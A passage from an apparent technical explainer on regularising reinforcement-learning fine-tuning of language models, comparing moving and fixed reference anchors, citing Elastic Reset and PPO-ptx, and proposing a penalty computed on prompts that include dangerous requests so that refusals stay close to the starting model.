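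| Completed phases | Moving anchor only | With a fixed anchor, $\lambda=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 55 | 9.2 |
| 6 | 163,000 | 38 |
| No limit | grows without bound | 55 |

The fixed anchor would also stop the labeller's error of 0.02 in the earlier example from ever changing the odds by more than a factor of 1.5. However, $\lambda$ limits real improvements in the same way.

The combination differs from ordinary on-policy training with a fixed reference only when each phase has several updates, because the moving anchor has no effect with just one. RLHF with PPO and TRPA already use both kinds of restraint. Ackermann and colleagues describe two other ways to keep a link to earlier training. Elastic Reset periodically replaces the trained model with a moving average of its own weights, then resets the average to the starting model. PPO-ptx adds a loss for imitating pretraining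 text to keep scores on standard benchmarks from falling.

A fixed penalty directly constrains the model only on the prompts where the developer computes it. If these are all requests for summaries, the loss doesn't measure changes in how the model responds to dangerous requests. The developer could instead compute the penalty on a separate set of prompts that includes such requests. This would hold refusals close to the starting model's while leaving the summaries free to change. Like the penalty in HyPO, this penalty would need samples from the current model but no new labels.
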